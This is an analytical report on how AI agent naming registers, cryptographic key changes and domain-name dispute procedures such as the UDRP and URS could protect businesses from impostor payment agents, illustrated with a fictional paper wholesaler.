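If one firm runs both the registration authority and the log, it can record a false entry as easily as a true one, even if it publishes the log's root on an outside ledger. But if the firm kept two versions of the log, showing customers one with the false entry and Norfield one without it, the ledger would expose this as long as both the customers and Norfield checked their roots against it.

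A dishonest or hacked firm could also have the private CA issue an identity certificate and never log it, much as DigiNotar's intruder left no record of the Google certificate. Chrome blocks this on the web by refusing unlogged certificates. ANS clients refuse them only if they require the log check, and by default they proceed without it when they can't reach the log. For a $50,000 invoice, the customer should configure its agent to stop if it can't reach the log.

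### DNSid and blockchain registers

DNSid removes the registration authority, so a false entry for Norfield requires Norfield's signing key. Someone who steals that key can publish a record at their own address that names norfield.example as the accountable entity, and the record will verify. They also choose the log. A domain owner can watch the web's certificate logs because browsers accept only a limited number of them, but the DNSid draft allows almost any kind of log and lets anyone run one, so Norfield would not know which logs to watch.

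Once Norfield discovers the fraud, it can stop it by removing the stolen key from its website. Every false record then fails, but so does every genuine record that relied on the same key, because Ihsanullah requires the current key to match the one in an agent's first log entry. The genuine agents would have to register again without their old histories. Ihsanullah leaves a way to carry histories over to a new key for a later version. Until that exists, Norfield should use a separate signing key for each important agent, so that one theft doesn't erase all their records.

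On a blockchain register, many computers check each entry, and no company can insert one in Norfield's name. Everyone sees the same log, so a theft is easy to spot, but there may be nobody who can reverse it.

| | ANS | DNSid | Blockchain register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make a false entry for Norfield | The registration authority, or an intruder there | A thief with Norfield's signing key | A thief with Norfield's key |
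| Where it would show | One log per registration authority | A log of the thief's choice | The shared ledger |
| Who can undo it | The registration authority | Norfield, at the cost of its agents' histories | Nobody, unless someone can change the contract |

### When the mathematics fails

All of these schemes assume that nobody can work out a private key from the public one. If someone finds a fast way to do this for one signature algorithm, every key of that type becomes insecure at once, even if nobody breaks into any system. The attacker would have many targets, because agent cards, certificates and logs contain thousands of public keys.

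By default, ANS signs with ES256, a common algorithm based on elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer would break it. In 2024 NIST published replacements that it expects to resist such machines, including ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. It also published a draft timetable that would rule out ES256 after 2035.

| Algorithm | What an attacker would have to solve | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
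| ES256 | A problem on elliptic curves | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |
| ML-DSA, smallest version | Problems on lattices, which are grids in many dimensions | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
| SLH-DSA, smallest signature | Breaking a hash function | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes |

New algorithms carry their own risk, because fewer people have tried to break them. HAWK was a candidate for a further quantum-resistant standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, as Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, its model Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. At 128 bits, for example, that cuts the attacker's work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. The attack didn't force anyone to replace a key, because nobody had deployed HAWK and ML-DSA rests on different lattice problems,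 but it showed how quickly a promising algorithm can become unusable.

An agent naming scheme therefore has to let holders change algorithms, possibly at short notice. Courtney and colleagues require support for this, as does Ihsanullah. The sizes in the table make it difficult. DNSid keeps public keys on websites and publishes only links to them in the domain's records, partly because some of the new keys are so large, but it puts the signature itself in the record. An ML-DSA signature would take more than 3,200 characters there, and many lookups would have to switch to a slower method to fetch it.

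In DNSid, an agent's old key signs for its new one. Once the old key's signature algorithm is broken, anyone can forge that handover, so the agent has to change keys beforehand. A log helps prove that it did. If the handover is in a log whose root was recorded on an outside ledger before the break, a forger can't insert a competing handover with an earlier date, as long as the hash function and the ledger remain secure.

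Planned replacement is already routine on the web. Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles* sets a policy of no longer trusting a CA's root for websites once its key is more than 15 years old. *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)* describes plans to retire more roots on that schedule. Norfield's customers never notice, because they have norfield.example on file and their software accepts whatever current key a CA has tied to that name.

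An identifier computed from a key doesn't have this advantage. If Norfield changes the key, the identifier changes, and every customer has to learn the new one. Norfield can keep an ENS name by transferring it to an account with a new key, but it has to do so before the old algorithm is broken.

An impostor could also exploit the change by telling customers that Norfield has replaced its key. That message is as plausible as a notice of a new bank account, which fraudsters already use to steal from accounts departments. Norfield can prepare by generating a backup key pair with a different kind of algorithm, such as SLH-DSA, and storing the private key offline. It would give each customer the backup public key when they sign the contract, and the customer's payment agent would accept a new main key only if it was signed with the backup private key.

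## Does arbitration after registration work? The record of domain name disputes

A backup key helps Norfield's customers recognize the real company, but it does not stop the impostor from using norfield-payments.example on anyone else. For that, Norfield needs someone who can take the name away. For .com and most endings like it, the usual route is arbitration under the UDRP. It has resolved more than 125,000 cases since 1999, according to WIPO and ICA's *Final Report of the WIPO-ICA UDRP Review Project Team* (2025). WIPO, the World Intellectual Property Organization, is the United Nations agency that drew up the UDRP and hears most of the cases. ICA, the Internet Commerce Association, represents people who invest in domain names and sometimes have to defend them.

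### Two remedies for squatting

In 1995 Dennis Toeppen registered panavision.com, a name that Panavision, a maker of film cameras, wanted. He used the site to show photographs of the town of Pana, Illinois, and offered to give up the name for $13,000. When the company refused, he registered panaflex.com, after one of its cameras. He also held about a hundred other names, including deltaairlines.com and lufthansa.com.

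In 1998 a US appeals court ruled for Panavision under a law that protects famous trademarks against commercial uses that weaken them. It held that trying to sell a domain name to the trademark's owner was such a use. That reasoning would not have helped a regional paper wholesaler, whose trademark is not famous, and a US court had little power over a squatter abroad.

Two broader remedies followed in 1999. ICANN adopted the UDRP that August. Registrars write the policy into their contracts, so anyone who buys a .com name, in any country, agrees to take part in a UDRP proceeding if a trademark owner complains.

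In November the US Congress passed the Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act. It lets a trademark owner sue anyone who registers, sells or uses a confusingly similar name with a bad-faith intent to profit from the mark. The mark no longer has to be famous. A court can award $1,000 to $100,000 per name without proof of actual losses. If the squatter is unknown or out of the court's reach, the owner can sue the domain name itself where its registry is located, which for .com is Virginia. In that kind of suit the owner can win only the name, not damages.

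### A case from complaint to transfer

Norfield first chooses one of the five organizations that ICANN has approved to run UDRP cases. For a case covering up to five names, WIPO has long charged $1,500 for one arbitrator, called a panelist, or $4,000 for three, not including lawyers' fees. Norfield pays the whole WIPO fee unless it asked for one panelist and the registrant wants three, in which case they split it.

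| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the name and confirm who holds it | Registrar | Two business days after the request |
| Answer the complaint | Registrant | 20 days, plus four on request |
| Appoint a single panelist | Provider | Five days |
| Decide | Panelist | 14 days |
| Wait before carrying out the decision | Registrar | 10 business days |

The registrar is not allowed to warn the registrant before locking the name, because a warned squatter could transfer it to someone else. Registrars can respond quickly. In a dispute over grinderscape.org, WIPO (2026) received the complaint on May 27 and asked the registrar for confirmation on June 1. The registrar replied the same day with the registrant's contact details.

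The lock leaves the website and email running, so the impostor could go on sending invoices throughout the case. Panelists work from documents, normally without a hearing, and a decision typically comes about two months after the complaint, according to GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025*, from a law firm that tracks these disputes. With the waiting period, Norfield would need about two and a half months to get a name that the impostor had used for a week before attempting the $50,000 fraud. (A faster suspension procedure covers many newer endings but not .com.)

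The panelist can only order that the name be transferred or cancelled, and can't make the impostor repay anyone. A cancelled name goes back on sale, and the impostor could buy it again, so trademark owners nearly always ask for a transfer.

Unlike most arbitration awards, the decision isn't final. If the registrant shows within the 10 business days that it has sued Norfield, the registrar takes no action on the name until the court case ends. In its complaint, Norfield has to accept the jurisdiction of a court where either the registrar or the registrant is located.

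### The three-part test

Norfield has to prove three things:

1. The domain name is identical or confusingly similar to a trademark in which Norfield has rights.
2. The registrant has no rights or legitimate interests in the name.
3. The registrant registered the name in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

Norfield can meet the first part without a registered trademark if it shows that customers recognize the name as its own. CircleID's *Can an Open-Source Project Have Unregistered Trademark Rights?* discusses a recent WIPO case in which an open-source project called Libbitcoin gained unregistered trademark rights through recognition by a community of programmers. Small companies that publish agents may need this rule, since many will not have registered a trademark.

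The registrant can defend itself on the second part by showing that it was already using the name for an honest business, that people commonly know it by that name, or that it makes fair, noncommercial use of it. The plumbing firm called Norfield could rely on either of the first two defenses.

The policy then lists four signs of bad faith. ICANN's *Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (2026), a draft that adds some proposed clauses to the rules in force, keeps the original four:

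| Sign of bad faith | An example with Norfield |
|---|---|
| Getting the name mainly to sell it to the trademark owner or a competitor for more than it cost | The speculator who wants $20,000 for norfield-agent.example |
| Keeping the owner from using its trademark in a domain name, as part of a pattern | Someone who holds the names of 40 wholesalers |
| Registering the name mainly to disrupt a competitor | A rival who buys norfieldpaper.example and leaves an error page there |
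| Attracting visitors for commercial gain by causing confusion | A shop that passes off its own paper as Norfield's |

The list is open-ended, so panels can also count fraud by email. In one 2025 case on WIPO's list of notable decisions, a fraudster used a domain name to nearly divert $800,000 to a false bank account. In another, the impostor joined an existing email conversation from a look-alike address. The complainants won both cases. The rules therefore fit invoice fraud well enough, but their weakness is the time they take.

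### Where the test gets difficult

Many trademarks are also ordinary words. A registrant may keep apple-recipes.com for a site about apples, but someone else can use the same word to try to profit from a famous company. Panels usually look at what the registrant did with the name and whether the word's ordinary meaning explains that use.

The argument has spread to invented names that investors call "brandable". In a 2025 case, an investor said a domain name combined words from Greek, Turkish and English. The panel required the investor to show that the whole name had a meaning apart from the complainant's trademark. In another 2025 case, the trademark itself included ".AI", and the registrant's choice of that ending swayed the panel toward the trademark owner. More agent companies will probably have trademarks that include ".AI".

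Bad-faith use is also hard to prove when a registrant does nothing with a name. In 2000 an unknown registrant held telstra.org, the name of Australia's largest phone company, without putting up a website or offering it for sale. The panelist ruled that passive holding could count as use in bad faith. Telstra's trademark was widely known, the registrant had given false contact details, and the panelist could not think of an honest use. Panels have followed the decision ever since. It would help Norfield less, because a stranger could plausibly have picked that name without knowing of the paper wholesaler.

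Oki Data, a printer maker, lost a case in 2001 against an authorized repair business that used okidataparts.com. The panel accepted that a dealer may use a brand in its domain name if it actually sells the brand's goods, sells nothing else on the site, accurately states its relationship with the brand's owner, and doesn't try to buy up all the matching names. If a stationery shop ran an agent at norfield-reorders.example that sold only Norfield paper, it could meet all four conditions on its website, but a customer's agent might read only the agent card, where naming the provider is optional. A fair rule for agents would require the shop to state its relationship with Norfield on the card too.

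Critics of a company may use its name in a web address without wanting to sell anything. WIPO and ICA write that most panels still transfer a domain name identical to the trademark, because visitors will assume the trademark owner runs the site. A dissatisfied customer is therefore safer using norfield-complaints.example than "norfield" alone with another ending. Panels used to disagree openly about such cases, partly along national legal lines, and some observers think differences remain.

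The third part requires that the name was both registered and used in bad faith, so a complaint fails against a registrant who got the name honestly, even if it misuses the name later. This protects people who had a name first. CircleID's *Older Than the Trademark* describes three 2026 decisions in which panels found that the complainants had abused the process by pursuing names older than their trademark rights.

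The same rule could hurt Norfield. Suppose a contractor registers norfield-billing.example with Norfield's consent, runs its invoicing agent there, and keeps billing customers after the contract ends. Because the contractor registered the name honestly and only later used it dishonestly, a UDRP complaint would probably fail and Norfield would have to sue. A 2009 panel tried to close this gap in Octogen, but later panels decided that the policy's text didn't allow it. Nominet, the registry for .uk, accepts bad conduct in either registration or use as grounds for a complaint. A register for agents should do the same when a contractor or employee got the name with the complainant's permission, since contractors will run many agents.

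### The caseload

WIPO handled a record 6,282 cases in 2025, up from the 6,168 that Domain Name Wire reports for 2024. GigaLaw, however, found that decisions across all five providers fell very slightly. Both can be true because WIPO counts new cases, including those under the separate rules of some country-code domains, while GigaLaw counts decisions under the UDRP, and the other four providers issued about 44% of those.

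The number of decisions has since begun to grow again. GigaLaw (2026) reported a rise of more than 11% in the second quarter of 2026. Domain Brief's *Die Zahl der UDRP-Entscheidungen steigt im dritten Quartal um 16 Prozent* (2026) reported 2,527 decisions in the third quarter, 16% more than a year earlier. More cases could mean more squatting, or only that more trademark owners are filing complaints.

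Either way, arbitration reaches few of the bad names. Decisions in 2025 covered 13,739 domain names, a tiny fraction of the millions of new names that ended up on blocklists, though many of those imitate no trademark and fall outside the UDRP. The policy also works outside the statistics. Philip Corwin, a lawyer who helped found ICA, notes in CircleID's *UDRP Review Is a Test of the MSM* that many registrants give up a name when they receive a letter threatening a complaint. (MSM stands for ICANN's "multistakeholder model".)

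But the same companies keep having to file complaints. The retailer Carrefour filed the most in the third quarter of 2025, with 33 cases according to Domain Name Wire (2025), and again a year later, with 32. Taking names away from squatters evidently does little to deter others.

### Why a 95% win rate proves little

In the third quarter of 2026, panels ordered 3,864 domain names transferred and 57 cancelled, and rejected the complaints about 196, so complainants won about 95% of the names. Over its whole history, WIPO has dismissed about 7,000 of almost 80,000 cases, or about 9%, though the total includes cases the parties settled.

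The win rate might show that nearly all registrants in these cases are squatters, or that panels rarely listen to honest ones. Suppose a share s of registrants are squatters, who always lose, and a share e of the honest registrants lose too. Complainants then win a share

s + (1 − s) × e

of the cases. Three very different systems would all produce a win rate of 94%:

| Squatters per 1,000 registrants | Honest registrants | Honest registrants who lose their names |
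|---|---|---|
| 940 | 60 | 0 |
| 880 | 120 | 60 |
| 800 | 200 | 140 |

Most registrants never answer the complaint. WIPO and ICA attribute this to "indefensible" squatting, and for names like norfield-payments.example that seems right. A registrant who paid $10 for a name to use in a fraud has no reason to defend it. But an honest registrant may also stay silent, because a lawyer would cost more than the name is worth or because the notice looked like spam. Because notices can be mistaken for spam, WIPO and ICA want every registrar to send its customer a second one.

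Comparing different kinds of case is more informative. Heaton (2026), in *What decides a .uk domain dispute*, analyzed all 5,525 published decisions under Nominet's procedure:

| Type of case | Complainants' success |
|---|---|
| Misspelled brand | 98% of 603 cases |
| Brand plus another word, such as "support" | 92% |
| The exact brand name | 85% |
| A dispute with a former employee or business partner | 80% |
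| A dictionary word | 1 of 8 cases |

Complainants win less often when the domain is the exact brand name than when it is a misspelling, which would not happen if panels approved every complaint. This is probably because two businesses can honestly share a name, but hardly anyone misspells one by accident. The type of party, the shape of the name, the year and whether the registrant replied barely predicted the outcome. A model using these facts was right 86.3% of the time, compared with 86.1% for always guessing that the complainant would win.

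Heaton's figures come from a different policy with its own appeals, and eight cases about dictionary words are too few to give a reliable rate. The figures still make the first row of the earlier table more believable for misspellings and brand names with an added word. People can easily judge both kinds of name, and an invoice fraudster is likely to use them.

ICANN's providers could test the harder cases by choosing 200 unanswered complaints at random and paying a lawyer to argue for each registrant. A second panel, unaware of the first result, would decide each case again. If it reached a different outcome in only two or three cases, a registrant's failure to respond would be good evidence of squatting.

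### Who chooses the panel

The complainant chooses the provider and usually pays it, so a provider that often ruled for registrants could lose business. Michael Geist's *Fair.com?* (2001) examined more than 3,000 decisions. Complainants won about 82% of the time at both WIPO and the provider now called Forum, but only 63% at eResolution, which got few cases and closed later that year.

Geist also found that complainants won 83% of cases decided by one panelist, whom the provider appoints, and 60% of cases decided by three, whom both sides help choose. At Forum, six people decided more than half of the single-panelist cases and ruled for complainants 94% of the time.

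Part of the gap has an innocent explanation. A registrant who pays for half of a larger panel probably has a valuable name and a decent defense, so the case would be closer under any panelist. *The Market for Private Dispute Resolution Services* (Kesan and Gallo, 2005) also found that complainants cared about how quickly a provider decided. Neither point explains why Forum assigned so many cases to six panelists.

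Recent results differ less between providers. GigaLaw's *Domain Dispute Digest* (2025) gives these figures for the second quarter of 2025:

| Provider | Decisions | Share of names transferred or canceled |
|---|---|---|
| WIPO | 1,179 | 95.4% |
| Forum | 614 | 92.9% |
| Czech Arbitration Court | 227 | 97.8% |
| Asian Domain Name Dispute Resolution Centre | 46 | 97.8% |
| Canadian International Internet Dispute Resolution Centre | 11 | 66.7% (8 of 12 names) |

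Complainants don't choose a provider on win rate alone, since they win more often at the Czech court than at Forum, yet Forum hears more cases. The Canadian figure covers only 12 names, so it means little. These numbers can't rule out Geist's worry, however, because the provider that ruled for registrants most often in 2001 is no longer in business.

A register for agents can avoid the question by assigning cases to providers at random. For the UDRP, reformers have proposed that providers at least rotate cases among their panelists. WIPO and ICA's team couldn't agree on rotation or on whether panelists should be allowed to represent clients in other UDRP cases. Some members worried that a ban on doing both would leave too few experts and would most harm lawyers who practice alone.

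### Appeals

The UDRP has no internal appeal. A losing registrant can go to court, but the result depends on the country. In the United States, the Anticybersquatting Act lets registrants sue to get their names back. In 2003, a US appeals court ruled for a company that had lost barcelona.com to the city's council, because US trademark law gave the council no exclusive right to the city's name. English law is less helpful to registrants. In *Yoyo.email v Royal Bank of Scotland* (2015), the High Court held that a panel's decision did not by itself give the losing registrant a claim.

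Nominet does have an appeals panel, and only 4 of its 237 decisions in 2024 went to appeal. At the same rate, the roughly 8,200 UDRP decisions that WIPO and Forum issued in 2025 would have led to about 140 appeals. That seems manageable, although the UDRP has no free mediation stage to settle some disputes first. A fee would also be needed to discourage squatters from appealing just to keep a name longer.

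Corwin wants appeals mainly to make decisions consistent across the five providers. WIPO, one of the five, publishes a summary of how panels have usually read the policy. Corwin would require panelists at every provider to follow it and let a party appeal when they don't. This would make outcomes easier to predict, but it would also bind the other providers to a competitor's reading of the rules.

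### No penalty for either side

A squatter who loses a case loses a name that cost perhaps $10, while Norfield has paid at least $1,500 to get it. If the squatter offered norfield-agent.example for $1,000, Norfield would save money by paying. In the first UDRP case, Michael Bosman had bought worldwrestlingfederation.com for $100 and offered it to the wrestling company for $1,000. The company filed a complaint anyway and won. That makes sense for a business that expects more squatters, but a small wholesaler might just pay.

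Many people on both sides would like the loser to pay the winner's costs. WIPO and ICA rejected the idea because a panel cannot collect money from a squatter, who may have given a false address. Complainants are easier to find, so in practice only they would pay. Registrants could put down a deposit when they buy a name, but every honest buyer would have to pay it too. The Anticybersquatting Act allows damages, but Norfield would have to find the squatter and pay for a lawsuit.

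Complainants can also misuse the system by trying to take a name from its rightful holder, which is called reverse domain name hijacking. Panels have found this in some 500 WIPO cases, about one in 14 of those WIPO dismissed. According to GigaLaw, panels found it in 1.3% of decisions across all providers in the second quarter of 2025.

One of these cases concerned ks.com, a valuable two-letter name. The panel found that the complainant had claimed to be companies that no longer existed or never had, and had apparently fabricated a document. In another case, the complainant filed against the holder of watertimer.com after failing to buy the name. The policy's only penalty is the panel's published statement that the complaint was abusive. Complainants thus risk only their fee and some embarrassment for a chance at a name that may be worth far more.

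The true rate is probably higher than 1.3%, because panels rarely make the finding when a registrant hasn't answered. An honest registrant who misses the email is the easiest target, and their case would be recorded as an ordinary transfer.

### Does the policy favor trademark owners?

Only trademark owners can file a complaint, which favors them. A small business that nobody recognizes, or a person whose ordinary surname someone else has registered as a domain, has to go to court. But the complainant must prove all three parts of the test, so a registrant who wins on any one of them keeps the name. Honest registrants who defend themselves can do well. Heaton reports that one professional investor won 28 .uk cases in a row.

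According to Domain Brief's *Die Reform ist vorbereitet, begonnen hat sie niemand* (2026), ICA has long accused the UDRP of putting domain holders at a disadvantage. But in the 2025 review, it joined WIPO in concluding that the procedure generally works well and doesn't need an overhaul.

That agreement is weaker evidence about ordinary registrants. ICA's members trade in names and know how to answer a complaint, and the only member of the project's 16-person team listed as a registrant was a professional investor. Corwin, a former ICA lawyer, points out that investors benefit from high resale prices for names, while other registrants do not.

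### What the 2025 review recommended

The team consulted 28 other experts and considered 80 public comments before publishing in December 2025. WIPO and ICA's *Executive Summary Table of Recommendations* (2025) sorts the proposals by how far the team agreed:

| Result | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Agreed and ready | A second notice from the registrar; firmer enforcement against slow registrars; consent from both sides before a complainant can withdraw; money from ICANN |
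| Agreed in principle, details missing | Appeals; a faster track for clear cases; permanent cancellation; rules for names below the main domain; covering some names registered in good faith but later misused |
| Left open | How to choose and train panelists; criticism sites; whether to protect more than trademarks |
| Rejected | Making the loser pay; compulsory mediation; a time limit for complaints |

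WIPO and ICA calculate that one cent from each registration or renewal would raise about $2 million a year, which could reduce fees for small businesses on either side of a dispute. This would shift part of the cost of disputes to registrars and registries, which earn money from squatters' names and pay almost nothing toward it.

The team rejected a time limit on complaints because a squatter shouldn't benefit from having gone unnoticed. Panels can already treat a long delay as a weakness in the complainant's case. Some members wanted to require complainants to explain any delay, which seems reasonable when a name has been in use for 20 years.

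The proposal on names below the main domain matters most for agents. The UDRP generally covers norfield.example but not norfield.agenthost.example, which belongs to whoever owns agenthost.example. A panel could only transfer or cancel agenthost.example itself, along with every agent on it. The UDRP therefore largely doesn't cover the fake agents on the shared hosts in GoDaddy's register.

WIPO and ICA propose that companies selling or licensing such addresses write the UDRP into their customers' contracts. Some businesses that sell names under de.com and similar domains already accept disputes this way. The same clause could bind agent hosts, though a free host may not think of itself as selling names.

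### ICANN's own review

ICANN committed in 2011 to reviewing the UDRP and hasn't begun. In 2016 it decided to look first at the newer trademark protections it had created for domain endings launched after 2012. A contributor to CircleID (2016) guessed this first phase would take at least 12 to 18 months. It took more than four years, and ICANN's board approved 35 recommendations in January 2022.

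The second phase was to cover the UDRP, but it has been postponed repeatedly since 2023, according to GAC's *Review of the Uniform Dispute Resolution Procedure (UDRP)*, a briefing for the governments that advise ICANN. The GNSO Council, which manages policy for generic domain endings, wanted to finish carrying out the first phase before starting the second (GNSO Council, 2025). In May 2025 it put off drafting a charter for another six months and asked ICANN's staff to collect data on cases since 2012 (GNSO Council, 2025).

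That period has passed, and in mid-September 2026 the review had no charter or start date. It wasn't on the program for ICANN's October meeting in Bali either. The remaining work from the first phase is due by the end of this year, and finishing it would remove the Council's main reason for waiting. CircleID reported that no registrar or registry representative agreed to join a panel on the review at an industry meeting in April.

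Corwin argues that ICANN should consider WIPO and ICA's report but not adopt it wholesale, because ICANN's rules require its own community to develop policy. That is a fair objection to copying the appeals plan, which still has large gaps, but a weak reason to delay the second notice to registrants, which all sides of the team supported and some registrars already send.

A narrower change is further along. Intergovernmental organizations, such as UN agencies, often claim immunity from national courts, so a registrant who loses a name to one may be unable to sue. Under the June 2026 draft of the policy, the registrant would instead have 10 business days to request binding arbitration, in which new arbitrators would rehear the whole case. ICANN (2026) reported in September that some commenters supported the draft while others wanted more detail on how the arbitration would work. If ICANN adopts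 it, the UDRP will for the first time allow rehearings outside the courts, though only for a small group of cases.

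## Can disputes over agent names be decided in time and enforced?

A UDRP complaint takes about two months to reach a decision, while a fake payment agent can make money within minutes of going online. Agents had made about 165 million payments through Coinbase's x402 protocol by April 2026, according to Lowe. Payers can't reverse these payments, so a later ruling doesn't help someone who has already paid a fake agent.

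For $4,000 instead of the usual $1,500, WIPO now promises a decision within a month of the start of a case with up to five names and one panelist. The process can't be much faster because the UDRP gives registrants 20 days to reply. After the decision, the registrar waits another 10 business days before it transfers the name. GigaLaw's *A Faster Option for Resolving Domain Name Disputes Under the UDRP* notes that an abusive name can do harm every day until the case ends.

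### How many cases there could be

Panels issued 8,476 UDRP decisions in 2025, according to Domain Name Wire's *UDRP cybersquatting decisions fall in 2025* (2026). The table compares that with the number of disputes that agent names might produce. The last two rows use Lowe's projections for a year ahead.

| Registered agents | Disputes if 1% are contested | Share of the 2025 UDRP decisions | Disputes at the rate for domain names |
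|---|---|---|---|
| 174,000 (ANS, mid-2026) | 1,740 | 21% | 28 |
| 1 million (low projection) | 10,000 | 118% | 160 |
| 4.4 million (high projection) | 44,000 | 519% | 710 |

The 1% is an assumption. The last column uses the 2025 rate for domain names, when decisions covered about one name for every 6,200 new registrations under generic endings.

The number of disputes over agent names will probably depend mainly on the cost of complaining. Trademark owners ignore most bad names when they have to pay $1,500 plus a lawyer. If complaints were free and software wrote them, owners might contest every doubtful agent. Panels have already seen pleadings written with AI. According to WIPO, the panel in one 2025 case warned that AI-generated responses "are unlikely to inspire confidence" unless someone has checked them thoroughly. Panelists have to read such pleadings even if they find them unconvincing.

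The number of panelists also grows slowly. GigaLaw expects WIPO's caseload this year to be about double what it was eight years ago, while the ANS register grew by more than 50% in three weeks in June.

### The "Zelle support" agent

The fake Zelle agent in Lowe's scan joined the ANS register on May 27. It offered to look up people's orders and fix their account problems. Its address was on helpagent.club, the shared host that GoDaddy appears to run. Suppose Zelle's owner files a UDRP complaint. The table applies the test to this agent and to two invented ones:

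| Part of the test | The fake on helpagent.club | The same fake at zelle-support.example | An honest agent at zelle-receipts.example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the domain name confusingly similar to the trademark? | No, "helpagent" doesn't resemble "Zelle" | Yes | Yes |
| Does the registrant lack a legitimate interest? | No, the registrant runs a hosting service | Yes | Probably not |
| Did the registrant register and use the name in bad faith? | No, the host chose an ordinary name | Yes, to profit from confusion | No |
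| Result | The complaint fails | Transfer, after about two and a half months | The complaint probably fails |

Of the three fakes, only the one on helpagent.club is real, and the policy misses it. The fake's operator never registered a domain name, so the registrant in the case is the host.

The complaint would probably fail even if the address were zelle.helpagent.club, and the policy doesn't cover display names or directory entries such as "Zelle Official". An ANS operator can therefore claim in its display name or description to work for Zelle without using "Zelle" in any name a panel could transfer.

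The honest agent belongs to a bookkeeping firm. It sorts customers' Zelle receipts for their tax returns, and its card states that the firm is independent of Zelle. The UDRP gives a defense to a registrant who was already running an honest business under the name. ANS allows 150 characters for a description, which is enough to say what the agent does and whom it doesn't represent. Banning the word "Zelle" from every outsider's agent would remove this firm's agent along with the impostor.

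Zelle's owner would do better to write to the host, which can delete the agent without asking a panel. ANS could also act quickly. Courtney and colleagues set a target of under five minutes for a revoked certificate to appear on the public revocation lists, but their draft has no rule for deciding whether a claim like this one is false. A registration authority can suppress an agent whose live records don't match the log, but the fake's records could match, because registration doesn't require proof of a connection with Zelle.

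The log might not identify the person behind the fake either. When a platform registers an agent for a customer, the provider number in the log refers to the platform. The customer appears only through an optional Legal Entity Identifier, which an individual can't get. Zelle's owner would have to ask the host for a name, and ANS has no procedure for such requests. Courtney and colleagues leave dispute arbitration to a future paper on governance.

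### Suspension in three weeks

ICANN introduced a faster procedure in 2013, called Uniform Rapid Suspension (URS). It covers the endings that ICANN has added since then and a few older ones. That includes .club but not .com. A complaint costs $300 to $500, according to ICANN's *FAQs for Complainants and Respondents Regarding Uniform Rapid Suspension (URS) Proceedings* (2025). The owner of a registered trademark fills in a form with up to 500 words of explanation, and the case then follows a fixed timetable:

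| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Check the form, with no chance to correct mistakes | Provider | Two business days |
| Lock the name, which keeps working | Registry | 24 hours |
| Notify the registrant | Provider | 24 hours |
| Reply | Registrant | 14 days |
| Decide | One examiner | Three business days, as a goal |

If the owner wins, the registry points the name to a page about the suspension until the registration expires. The owner can pay to extend the suspension by a year but never receives the name, and anyone can register it afterwards.

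The examiner can uphold a complaint only on clear and convincing evidence, and must reject it if it raises a genuine question of fact. This protects honest registrants when decisions are fast, but it also gives fraudsters a reason to invent a question of fact. A WIPO panel similarly warned in 2025 that registrants could introduce complications simply to get a case treated as outside the UDRP. Language models now make plausible complications easy to write.

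ICANN's *Uniform Rapid Suspension System (“URS”)* (2026), a draft with some proposed changes, also lets a registrant who missed the deadline reply up to six months later. The name then works again while the examiner reconsiders. Allowing late replies is fair to someone who overlooked an email, but an impostor could use one to bring a fake payment agent back online.

The URS punishes false complaints more severely than the UDRP does. Two abusive complaints, or one deliberate falsehood, bar a trademark owner from the system for a year, and a second falsehood bars it permanently.

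Trademark owners have made little use of the URS. In 2014 and 2015 they filed 568 URS complaints, compared with 16,933 under the UDRP (Liu, Rafert and Seim, *Independent Review of Trademark Clearinghouse (TMCH) Services*, 2017). From February 2014 to December 2017, examiners suspended names in 723 cases, and in 531 of those the registrant had not responded (ICANN, *Staff compilation report*, 2018). The exclusion of .com explains much of the low use. Many owners also want to take over the name, but the URS can't transfer it to them.

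To compare the procedures, suppose a fake agent at its own domain takes $20 an hour until someone stops it:

| Route | Time until the fake stops | What it takes meanwhile | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UDRP case | About 75 days | $36,000 | $1,500 |
| WIPO's expedited service | About 44 days | $21,120 | $4,000 |
| URS | About 21 days | $10,080 | $300 to $500 |
| The host deletes the agent | One hour | $20 | Usually none |

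The URS is faster and cheaper than the UDRP, but neither would be fast enough to prevent the loss if a fake agent got a $50,000 invoice paid on its first day.

### Warnings before registration

ICANN's Trademark Clearinghouse is meant to prevent disputes. Since 2013, owners have been able to list their trademarks there for about $150 a year each, once the accounting firm Deloitte has verified them. Every new domain ending has to open with a "sunrise" period of at least 30 days, when only these owners can register names that match their trademarks. Then, for at least 90 days, anyone else who tries to register a matching name gets a warning and must acknowledge it. If they register the name anyway, the Clearinghouse notifies the trademark owner.

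A warning is given only when the requested name exactly matches a listed trademark, apart from small adjustments for spaces and punctuation. If Norfield listed its trademark, a stranger who asked for "norfield" would get a warning, but the impostor who asked for "norfield-payments" would not.

In a review of the system commissioned by ICANN, Liu, Rafert and Seim found that people abandoned 94% of about 1.8 million registration attempts that triggered a warning. They couldn't tell how many people the warnings deterred and how many would have given up anyway, and only one of the 54 registrars they asked for the data supplied any. They also had to count each registrar download of a trademark record as a registration attempt, which may inflate the figure.

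Many of the people who gave up were probably honest. The trademarks that triggered the most downloads included "hotel", "love", "cloud" and "one". Cartier and the magazine publisher Condé Nast had both listed "love", so someone starting a dating site could have received a legal warning about trademarks for jewelry and magazines.

The warnings' effect on squatters is less clear. Squatters who were put off could have waited 90 days for the warnings to stop, and disputes should then have become more common. Liu and colleagues found no such increase. Owners disputed 0.24% of matching names that outsiders registered during the warning period and 0.13% of those registered in the next 90 days. The comparison is imperfect because the later names had slightly less time to attract a complaint.

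Warnings would work even less well on software, because the ANS developer kit reduces registration to a single command and a program can acknowledge a notice that nobody reads. A register of agents should instead compare each new display name and description with a list of verified trademarks. On a match, it could ask the operator for either the trademark owner's signed permission or a statement of independence that appears on the agent's card. The bookkeeping firm could provide the statement in a minute. An impostor could lie, but customers' software would then read on the card that the agent doesn't represent Zelle.

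### Objecting to a whole ending

Companies can also object before a new ending such as .agent exists. This year ICANN took applications for new endings for the first time since 2012. The initial fee was $227,000 per application, according to Murphy's *New gTLDs* (2026). According to CaptainDNS's *New gTLD 2026*, ICANN received 1,615 applications, more than one of them for .agent, which headed the file of contested endings that ICANN published in October.

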